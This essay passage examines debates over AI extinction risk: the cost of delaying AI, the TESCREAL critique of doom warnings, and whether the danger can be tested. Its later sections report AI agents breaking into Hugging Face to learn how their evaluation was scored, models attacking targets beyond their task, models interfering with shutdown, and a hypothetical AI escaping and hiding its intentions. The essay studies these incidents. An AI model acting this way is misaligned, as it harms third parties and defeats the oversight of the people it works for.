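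### The cost of delay

The strongest argument against slowing down AI is that people would die waiting for it. Goertzel gave the example of his grandmother, and Kurzweil that of cancer patients. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, then people die every year it is delayed whom it could have saved, although nobody will ever be able to identify them.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that each year of delay costs 30 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive to lose theirs if the machine kills everyone. Counting only people now living, a delay is worth its cost if

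cut in the chance of extinction > lives lost per year × years of delay ÷ people alive

For a one-year delay this comes to 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or just under 0.4 percentage points, and for a 20-year delay it comes to 7.5.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can therefore support a one-year pause if it would remove about a thirteenth of the danger, which is not much to expect from a year's work. On these figures they can't support a 20-year halt, because even removing all of the danger would gain only 5 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligent AI, so for them the losses from a 20-year halt are small by comparison. These people could agree about the value of lives and cures and still want opposite policies.

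In some ways the figures make the opponents' case look stronger than it is. New medicines take years to reach patients, and AI far short of superhuman can already help researchers find some of them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that a catastrophe would stop people from enjoying the benefits at all, and Kurzweil's cancer patients would die too. The figures also leave out everyone not yet born. Bostrom included them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Readers who think we owe nothing to people who may never exist will find this absurd and give the patients much more weight.

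In other ways the calculation is too favorable to a slowdown. It assumes that people can resume work when they choose. The LessWrong critic of 2011 feared that a war or a long decline could end the opportunity permanently, in which case a halt would have prevented all the cures instead of postponing them. He had no estimate of how likely that was, but a supporter of a 20-year halt needs an estimate more than he did.

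The calculation also depends on the delay reducing the danger. For that to happen, researchers have to use the extra time to learn something about safety, and the people most likely to cause a disaster have to stop along with everybody else. If only the careful companies paused, as many lives would be lost to the delay as if everyone had, and whoever ignored the pause might be the one to build the machine.

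## The charge that the warnings conceal a utopian programme

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru think Yudkowsky wants far too much technology, whereas critics who call him a Luddite think he wants too little. Torres and Gebru argue that most people who warn about superintelligence hope for immortality, space settlement and "posthumans" (technologically altered or wholly digital beings who will take over from people like us). If so, those people don't object to building superintelligence and only fear losing control of it.

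### Seven movements and one acronym

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. According to the abstract carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, they asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence when nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined use. They blamed this ambition on seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the name of the organised transhumanist movement in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Cosmists look forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space, and longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

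Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, compared the bundle to suburbs that have sprawled into one another without clear boundaries. The movements overlap a lot. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came out of the Extropian movement, and Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later asked DeepMind and its rivals to pause.

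This history supports the claim that believers helped start the race. Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writes that OpenAI's founders thought the Singularity was near and persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley that they had to do something about it. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want to make money.

The most serious allegation is about eugenics. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres divide its history into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton and tried to control who had children. The second, to which they assign TESCREAL, began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. The link is transhumanism, whose early advocates included Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also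 find first-wave attitudes in the TESCREAL movements, above all a preoccupation with IQ. Torres also cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised for it in 2023, inadequately in Torres's view.

Huxley's presidency is relevant to what the believers would do with a machine that obeyed them, because someone who ranks people by intelligence may have strong views about who belongs in the improved future. It has no bearing on whether people could switch off a self-improving machine.

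Gebru and Torres call the hope and the fear of superintelligence "two sides of the same coin". Often the same people say that a machine with the right values would bring paradise and that one with the wrong values would kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres describing the visions of effective altruists and accelerationists as "more or less identical". Marc Andreessen seemed happy with this, and for a while he called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile.

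### What the label explains

Ozy Brennan, replying in Asterisk, agrees that the concept has a use. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in voting and free speech, which they rarely mention because they agree about them. Yudkowsky and Andreessen similarly share assumptions that outsiders may miss: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to the stars.

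Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a debate from the assumptions behind it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become a posthuman, and many do. Torres's 2023 article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven. The later definition would include someone who buys malaria nets because of effective altruism, reads LessWrong, and expects to live a normal human lifespan on Earth. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, also warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

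Torres argues that 20th-century atheists missed the purpose and hope that religion provides, so they invented a heaven of their own. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if working together for a better world makes a community religious, "I'm all for religion." This answer is a little too quick, because Torres also had in mind eternal life, frozen bodies awaiting revival and a godlike machine, which few ordinary humanists expect.

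### The statements the critics quote

In October 2025 Torres applied the argument to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. The review says that the authors want superintelligence as soon as they can control it, and that they "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct". Torres and Becker rely mainly on these statements:

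- In 2023, someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He replied that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."
- In a footnote to a 2024 report, MIRI said that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", and that people should build them only once they know how to do so safely.
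- In late 2024 Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind the idea of a better organism replacing him. "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better."
- In a later conversation with Daniel Faggella, who welcomes a successor to humanity, Yudkowsky imagined that sacrificing everyone was the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life. "I would ultimately make that trade-off," he said, but he denied that this was the choice we face.
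- In another conversation, which Torres doesn't date, he described a happy future of "beings of light having lots of fun". He suggested that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep it as a park.
- In Becker's 2025 book, he says that anyone who imagines something worse than mansions with robot servants for everybody is "not being ambitious enough".

Most readers of a book about preventing human extinction would want to know about the conversation with Faggella. Torres explains the conversation by distinguishing "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent only final extinction, and that *Homo sapiens* would therefore die out whether they succeeded or failed.

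The quotations don't quite support this. The most shocking ones are all Yudkowsky's, but Torres attributes the attitude to Soares as well. Being willing to make a terrible sacrifice in an imaginary case is also not the same as planning to make one. And in the passage about the park, Yudkowsky also saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth and refuse any changes to their brains, which is very different from killing them. It matters whether a species disappears because its members gradually decide to become something else or because a machine suddenly wipes them out, although someone who loves the species could reasonably mourn either outcome.

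Torres has a stronger case about children. Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have a human child when a transhuman one was possible, and compared this to deliberately having a "crippled" child. That is a judgement about which kinds of people should be born, and "eugenics" is a reasonably accurate word for it.

The accusation of concealment is weaker. MIRI published its footnote under its own name, and Yudkowsky has been describing his utopia in public since he was a teenager. Torres also quotes the two authors as saying that the problem of controlling a superintelligence "is possible to solve in principle", and that humanity shouldn't "be replaced by something bleak". An attentive reader could infer that they might welcome a safe machine, and a successor that wasn't bleak. But many readers won't, and the book would be more candid if it stated this outright.

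### Hope without fear, and fear without hope

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, makes a broader version of the charge in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He attacks an "ideology of technological salvation". Kirkus Reviews' list of its parts includes all of TESCREAL except Cosmism. The ideology's programme, as Farrell quotes it, is to "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." According to a Social Science Research Council description of the book, visions of an immortal life in space "fuel fears that overwhelm reason", including the fear that a rogue AI will exterminate humanity, and so take effort away from problems such as climate change.

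The charge may well be right about the psychology behind the warnings. SIAI's founders thought hard about what a superintelligence might do because they badly wanted one. People who want one may also be too quick to believe that it is coming soon. But many people who hope for superintelligence don't fear it, so the hope doesn't reliably produce the fear.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, defends transhumanism and space settlement. Yet in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), his hostile review of Becker, he calls the idea that advanced AI will exterminate us "unsupported nonsense and potentially very dangerous crying wolf". He argues that new forms of life don't have to destroy the old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and birds and lizards have lived alongside mammals for tens of millions of years. These cases show that old forms can survive, but a great many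 species haven't. Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, shares his hopes for the future and also rejects the Scary Idea, and Andreessen expects AI to go very well.

Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy and then demanding regulation to prevent it. But the two positions are consistent if trying to build superintelligence does harm even when it fails. A government can prosecute people for selling a worthless cancer cure without believing that the cure works. Gebru and Torres blame the pursuit of AGI for this kind of harm, saying that it already pollutes, exploits workers and produces unsafe products.

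Torres, the most persistent critic of the utopian programme, is the best example of fear without hope. Near the end of the review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres agrees with their central warning that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, perhaps as road-builders destroy an ant colony. Torres doubts that anyone is close to building one but thinks that nobody could ever control it, and therefore wants a permanent ban, which is a stricter policy than Yudkowsky asks for.

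### Which premises need utopia

People can separate the warnings from the utopian programme because the argument for danger, which Goertzel and Yudkowsky set out in slightly different forms, contains very little about paradise.

| Premise | Does it assume immortality, space settlement or posthumans? |
|---|---|
| People will build a machine far more capable than themselves. | No. It assumes that a computer can do what intelligence does. |
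| The machine could have almost any goal. | No. |
| Almost any goal would give it reasons to gain resources and stop people from switching it off. | No. There are enough resources on Earth. |
| It might become too powerful to stop before anyone could correct it. | No. |
| Nobody yet knows how to give it goals that are safe for people. | No, but somebody has to decide what "safe" and "people" mean. |
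| It would kill everyone, and that would be terrible. | No. Ordinary concern for living people is enough. |

The first premise comes closest to the utopians' beliefs. Anyone who hopes to copy a mind into a computer has to think that computers can be intelligent. But the copy would also have to be conscious and be the same person as the original. So someone could think that a machine will one day plan better than any general and still deny that anybody will ever live inside a computer.

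Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attacks some of the premises directly. He argues that nobody knows whether a computer can reproduce human intelligence, and that a program designed to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. The first doubt is fair, but the second objection doesn't address the usual argument, which is that domination is useful for achieving some other purpose, much as a company may want a monopoly only because it wants profits. Neither objection depends on what the believers hope for.

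Most of his paper concerns what he calls the "techno-utopian complex". This combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which says that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live, and strong longtermism, which gives overriding weight to the distant future. He thinks it has shaped the whole academic study of existential risk, including Bostrom's definition of the term. Bostrom counts any permanent failure to reach a "desirable future" of advanced technology as an existential risk. A peaceful world where people lived comfortably and fairly for a million years without much new technology would therefore belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks also included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children.

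Torres's suspicion about words is most convincing here. To the public, "existential catastrophe" suggests everybody dying. But by Bostrom's definition, the permanent ban that Torres wants could also count as one, and MIRI calls such an outcome tragic in a footnote. Anyone who gives a probability of existential catastrophe should say how much of it is the probability that everyone dies.

Utopian values can also make people less afraid. Ćirković quotes Robin Hanson's view that future AIs will be "literally our descendants", so we should no more fight them than we should fight our grandchildren. Someone who accepts this has one less reason to fear being replaced. Judging by his remark to Wolfram, Yudkowsky would accept some replacements and dread others. People who care only about existing people would object to all of them, so they have more outcomes to fear than he does.

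### A 5% chance, with and without the future

Suppose a person has no wish to live forever and hopes that nobody ever leaves Earth. A company tells her that its next machine has a 5% chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 400 million expected deaths, and she can object to the machine for that reason without having read Bostrom.

Now suppose somebody tells her that the real loss would be trillions of future lives. To accept this she needs several more premises:

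- Trillions of people would otherwise have lived.
- It is a loss when someone who would have had a good life is never born.
- These losses add up, so that a thousand times as many missing people is a thousand times as bad.

Only the first is a factual claim, and it is less fantastic than it sounds. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at the present rate a trillion more people would arrive in under 8,000 years, and nobody would have to leave Earth. Utopia comes in with the larger numbers. The figure of 10^52 future lives, which Torres takes from Bostrom, depends on settling space and running minds on computers. Bostrom gave it only a 1% chance of being right. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (The figures as Torres quotes them actually give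 a result ten billion times larger than that, which hardly affects the point.)

If the risk is 5%, the extra premises make little practical difference, because an expected 400 million deaths is already more than enough reason to stop. They become decisive if the risk is one in a billion. The woman who cares only about the living would then count eight deaths on average, about as many as in a bad road accident, while Bostrom's figures would still justify spending almost anything to avoid the risk.

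Brennan replies that nobody has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of AI. The people who work on the problem think that it is likely to arrive well before 2100 and that the danger is substantial, and philosophers in these movements mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes that need solving. So the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists, Brennan says, is factual. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate. (Later in the same essay, Brennan says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like", which can't also be true.)

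The factual disagreement is probably the larger one, but values also affect how much people will sacrifice. Yudkowsky's answer about survivors shows this. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the woman in the example could accept up to 400 million deaths to remove it. A nuclear war that killed half the world would kill ten times that many. For someone who mainly wants humanity to reach the stars, nearly any war is acceptable as long as enough people survive it. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds the machine, so he could defend much the same answer for the survivors' own sake. But he also mentioned the stars, and people who would have to live through the war are entitled to ask how much weight he gives them.

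### Who gets to choose

Even if every premise about danger were true, someone would still have to decide what to do with a safe machine. Torres objects that "affluent white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley" have designed a future and now want to impose it on everybody else. Grba makes a similar complaint about scholars of existential risk, whom he describes as mostly white men from wealthy Western countries. Farrell says a "monocultural community" has largely captured the AI debate, partly because AI companies control most of the data about what their systems can do.

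Brennan more or less concedes this, writing that the discussion needs more people who "didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16". Yudkowsky's plan to have the machine work out everyone's considered wishes doesn't remove the problem, because the programmers would still have to decide whose wishes to include, what counts as reflection, and what happens to people who want the machine to leave them alone.

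Critics who want a permanent ban on superintelligence would also be choosing the future for everyone, including patients whom a safe superintelligence might have cured. Brennan points out that Torres could hardly enforce such a ban against a nuclear power without threatening force. Becker is more modest, answering "I don't know" when he asks himself what should replace an immortal future in space. That answer is sensible if he thinks the choice doesn't belong to one writer, though Ćirković treats it as proof of intellectual bankruptcy.

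The charge affects when a halt to AI development should end. Yudkowsky and Soares would end it once engineers and mathematicians knew how to build the machine safely. Torres would say that, before work restarted, people who have never wanted to be beings of light would also have to agree that they wanted the machine at all.

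## Whether the claim of danger can be tested

Marc Andreessen complained in "Why AI Will Save the World" that nothing could ever show people who fear AI to be wrong. Hal Lindsey's timetable for the last days, by contrast, included a date, so everyone could see that it had failed. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, published his essay in June 2023, and it told people to stop "freaking out", as Guzman reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (2023).

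### Andreessen's case

Andreessen begins with what AI is. To him it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, and a program has no such history. He therefore calls the idea that AI will decide to kill us a "category error", and says that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. (Yudkowsky had used a toaster oven in 2001 as his example of what a superhuman AI would not be like.)

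Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know we were entering a danger zone. He says that people who believe in the danger mostly reply that nobody can prove it won't happen, and he concludes that their position is "non-scientific".

This and the violence he thinks the believers are calling for are his reasons for questioning their motives, which he says he would not normally do. Earlier in the essay, though, he had already suggested that people paid to spread panic about AI are probably cynics who stand to gain from it. He thinks some believers build AI and exaggerate its dangers to make their own work sound important, others are paid to worry, and the rest have joined an apocalypse cult. To support the last charge, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adds AI in brackets. The definition doesn't fit very well, because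 a ban on AI has to serve both as the dramatic event that saves the world and as the purified world that follows.

His cult charge, which he repeated in 2026 after the attack on Altman's home, therefore relies on his charge about evidence. If people can test the claim of danger, he has much less excuse for discussing the believers instead of the claim.

The argument that AI is dangerous needs only the claim that a machine will behave as if it had a goal, and researchers can observe behaviour. A chess program, for example, doesn't want to win in the way a person does, but it still chooses moves that help it win.

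Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, examined a spoken version of Andreessen's case. They took several hundred interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and had two language models independently break each guest's arguments into premises, with a third model to compare the results. Two doctoral students checked a sample from the latest version and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. The reconstruction gives Andreessen three main lines of argument:

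- Arguments for existential risk contain no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and claims of that kind are religious speculation.
- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the destruction of humanity is an extraordinary claim.
- The arguments contradict themselves. They imagine a machine that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a badly worded rule derails it.

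They contrast this with Yudkowsky's argument from another episode. He argues that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, so a system that understood its situation and could find security flaws might escape. It would try to do so unnoticed rather than ask people for help. Undetected, it could then improve itself until it was able to kill everyone.

Truong and colleagues found four conflicts between the two men. The two basic ones are whether the argument has any testable content and whether the escape makes sense, and the other two follow from these. Yudkowsky has the stronger case on the second. A machine can, without contradiction, understand exactly what its makers wanted and do something else, just as a good tax lawyer can understand what the legislature wanted and work around it.

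Each man is partly right about whether the claim of danger can be tested. Researchers can look for deception and escape in existing systems, but not for the claim's last step, in which everyone dies.

Truong and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and judged that 7,526 of them really conflicted. The speakers disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about values, so evidence should be able to change some of their minds.

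### No second attempt

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI will become safe the way turbojets did. Engineers started without a general theory of safety, built engines, found out what went wrong, and improved the design for decades. Roman Yampolskiy replied that existential risks allow no second chance.

If the forecast of catastrophe is right, no one will ever be able to confirm it, and every day before the catastrophe will seem to support the sceptics.

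A forecast of disaster from AI is still meaningful even though nobody has seen such a disaster. Nobody has seen a full-scale nuclear war either, and because the whole event can't be tested, people estimate its effects from the parts they can study, using test explosions, burned cities and climate models.

In a 2021 survey of sceptics' arguments, Yampolskiy conceded that superintelligent systems don't exist and that nobody can yet test whether they are safe. He therefore thought it reasonable to call doubts about them scepticism, and kept the word "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of systems already in use. But he wrote that an infinite number of pathways lead to a dangerous AI, and complained about sceptics who find a weakness in one without considering the others. He argued that even if every accident were avoidable, somebody could still build a malicious machine on purpose.

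Each of these points is fair by itself, but together they largely support Andreessen's objection that the claim can't be tested. If ruling out one route to danger always leaves infinitely many others, no discovery can count for much against the claim. Anyone who wants it to be testable has to say which routes are likely, and lower their estimate of the danger when one of those is ruled out.

At least three parts of the usual argument can be tested on existing systems:

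- Capable AI systems pursue goals that their makers didn't intend.
- They resist attempts to correct them or switch them off.
- They gain ability suddenly.

If all three turned out to be false of successive generations of systems, most of the case for extinction would be gone. Extinction would be more likely if all three turned out to be true, but the argument for it would still be missing several steps.

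### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were supposed to be taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. In August OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation.

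METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. METR did not think their main aim was to steal the answers.

This is strong evidence that AI systems can pursue goals nobody gave them, and can cooperate to do so in ways that harm a real company. It is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's statement that people control AI "like any other technology", because other technologies don't break into a company's systems to find out how their work will be graded.

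The motive matters, though. A student who breaks into the school office to read the marking scheme has done something seriously wrong, but he only wants a better mark. METR's finding fits Yudkowsky's view that a machine can do harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal without hating anyone. It doesn't show that these agents wanted power or survival, and METR inferred even the motive from what they did and wrote.

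*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports something closer to an experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The more capable model was therefore more than four times as likely to exceed its task, as Yudkowsky would predict. However, two models are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI doesn't offer Astra to the public without safeguards.

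In late September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. So the problem had persisted through a summer in which OpenAI had every reason to fix it. But the decision also helps the other side, because the company found the fault before release and withheld the model. Neither side can get much further without knowing how serious the failures were, since a model can exceed its authority by opening the wrong file or by attacking a hospital.

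However, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its September 2026 report on tests of the model. Misalignment risk here means the risk that the model causes serious harm by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. Opus 5.5 was among the strongest models in the world that month, so the rating is some evidence that developers can make a very capable system without making a very dangerous one.

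The rating is limited evidence. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and had disclosed in July that some of its earlier models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The rating also applies only to one model with its present abilities, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, which is about far more capable machines.

Andreessen would say that this is what he was complaining about, since bad behaviour counts for the theory but good behaviour never counts against it. Yudkowsky himself ruled this out in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If seeing something would make you more confident, failing to see it has to make you less confident, at least slightly.

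A "low" risk rating may only slightly weaken the claim of danger. To use invented figures, suppose a reader gives the claim a 50% chance. She expects a developer to rate a model of today's ability "low" 90% of the time if the claim is true, because such models are still too weak to cause the worst harm, and 99% of the time if it is false. A "low" rating should then lower her estimate to about 48%. A "high" rating, which she expects 10% of the time if the claim is true and 1% if it is false, would raise it to about 91%. A believer can therefore be reasonable in reacting far more strongly to bad news than to good, but not in ignoring good news altogether.

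The evidence that systems resist correction is weaker. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that several models sometimes interfered with being shut down mid-task, even when instructed to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated this result in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and found that the resistance disappeared when they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. This suggests that the resistance came more from unclear instructions than from a drive to survive. The finding is only partly reassuring, because people often give unclear instructions.

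Whether AI progress looks sudden depends on the measure. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that humans can solve completely, was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. That jump alone would suggest that a takeoff had begun, but the broader Epoch Capabilities Index has risen quickly and fairly steadily since 2024, by roughly 14 to 16 points a year. So far this counts somewhat against the sudden leap that SIAI feared, though it doesn't rule out a later one.

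### Prophecies with dates

Critics who call the forecast millennial usually expect a simpler test, in which the predicted date passes, nothing happens, and the believers find an excuse.

This expectation owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the social psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, had announced that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue her followers first. The researchers and their assistants secretly joined the group. By their account, midnight passed without a saucer, and a few hours later Martin received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had avoided reporters then began telephoning newspapers.

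Festinger and his colleagues thought that people who have given up jobs or possessions for a belief find it painful to admit a mistake. If these believers support one another, they may ease that pain by looking for converts, because the belief will seem more likely to be true if others share it. The case in their book became a classic example of what Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

Later researchers found the pattern less reliable. In *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962), Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described about a hundred Pentecostals who spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. When the war didn't come, the group kept its faith but didn't try hard to convert anyone.

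The historian Thomas Kelly went much further in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly opened archives. He argues that Martin's group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due and fell apart soon afterwards. He also accuses the researchers of interfering, saying that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and helped bring about the events he was there to observe. Kelly may overstate how completely the members gave up, since Martin went on delivering messages from higher beings for decades under another name. But critics can no longer use *When Prophecy Fails* as good evidence that believers generally grow more fervent when a prophecy fails.

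Readers can check forecasts that gave dates, and Yudkowsky's early ones were wrong. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collects several. Around 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In about 2001, he expected his institute's own AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Vernor Vinge's forecast has held up better so far. He said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

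Yudkowsky dropped his forecast of a nanotechnology war, disowned most of what he had written at the time, and became reluctant to name years. He didn't claim that his essays had prevented the war. This is a much better response than Martin's message from God. A sceptic may still notice that he kept predicting extinction and changed its cause from nanotechnology to AI. Garfinkel thought this record was a reason to defer to Yudkowsky less, and it is hard to disagree.

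The one date Yudkowsky can still miss comes from a 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030. A win for Caplan would only show that Yudkowsky was wrong about timing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Soares, makes a claim about what will happen if somebody builds superhuman AI, and no date can refute that claim.

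### How forecasters revise their dates

Today's forecasters mostly publish probabilities and change them in public. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and may then take over everything else. By that November its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his own estimate was around 2030. In April 2026 he and his colleagues Lifland and Halstead estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with METR's figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Other things being equal, the faster rate brings their dates closer again.

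On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" has moved later even though AI has improved enormously. In July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first fully general system. The delay may be partly because the question requires a single system to pass some rather odd tests, including one on the old video game Montezuma's Revenge.

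A predicted date can slip without bad faith. Suppose someone thinks a machine is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, so the middle of the range is five years away. If three years pass without it, seven years of the range remain, and the middle is now six and a half years from the start. The date has slipped by a year and a half, although the forecaster has done nothing wrong. A date that always stays the same distance away, as the date for nuclear fusion power has often seemed to, is more suspicious.

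The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

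These forecasters behave quite unlike Martin's group as Festinger described it. Their dates differ by two decades, they revise them both earlier and later, and they publish evidence against their own forecasts. But the dates are for the arrival of a capable machine, so a forecaster could be right about 2032 without knowing whether anyone would get hurt.

### What would count against the danger

In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the institute's researchers Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out what would change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants spent weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best questions was whether an independent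 evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

So some people who fear AI have named an observation that would make them fear it less. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the groups from roughly 20 percentage points to 19. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

When Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, they had the same trouble finding anything to bet on that would happen before the end of the world. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this should roughly double an observer's odds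 on Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's, but it has little bearing on whether AI will kill anyone.

Several findings would count against the danger itself. Tests by both developers and outsiders might show that unintended behaviour becomes rarer as systems grow more capable. Progress might stall well short of superhuman ability. The most convincing evidence would be machines far more capable than people working among us for years and still accepting correction, but getting that evidence means taking the risk first.

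In Yudkowsky's argument, as Truong and colleagues reconstructed it, a sufficiently intelligent AI hides its intentions until it can escape. A friendly machine and a treacherous one would then behave equally well in every test, so good behaviour would not be evidence either way. This problem isn't absurd, since people face it with human spies, but it is the part of the argument that best fits Andreessen's description. Researchers could tell the two machines apart if they could read a system's plans from its internal workings. Yudkowsky could answer much of Andreessen's charge by saying in advance which results from such research would make him less afraid, and by how much.
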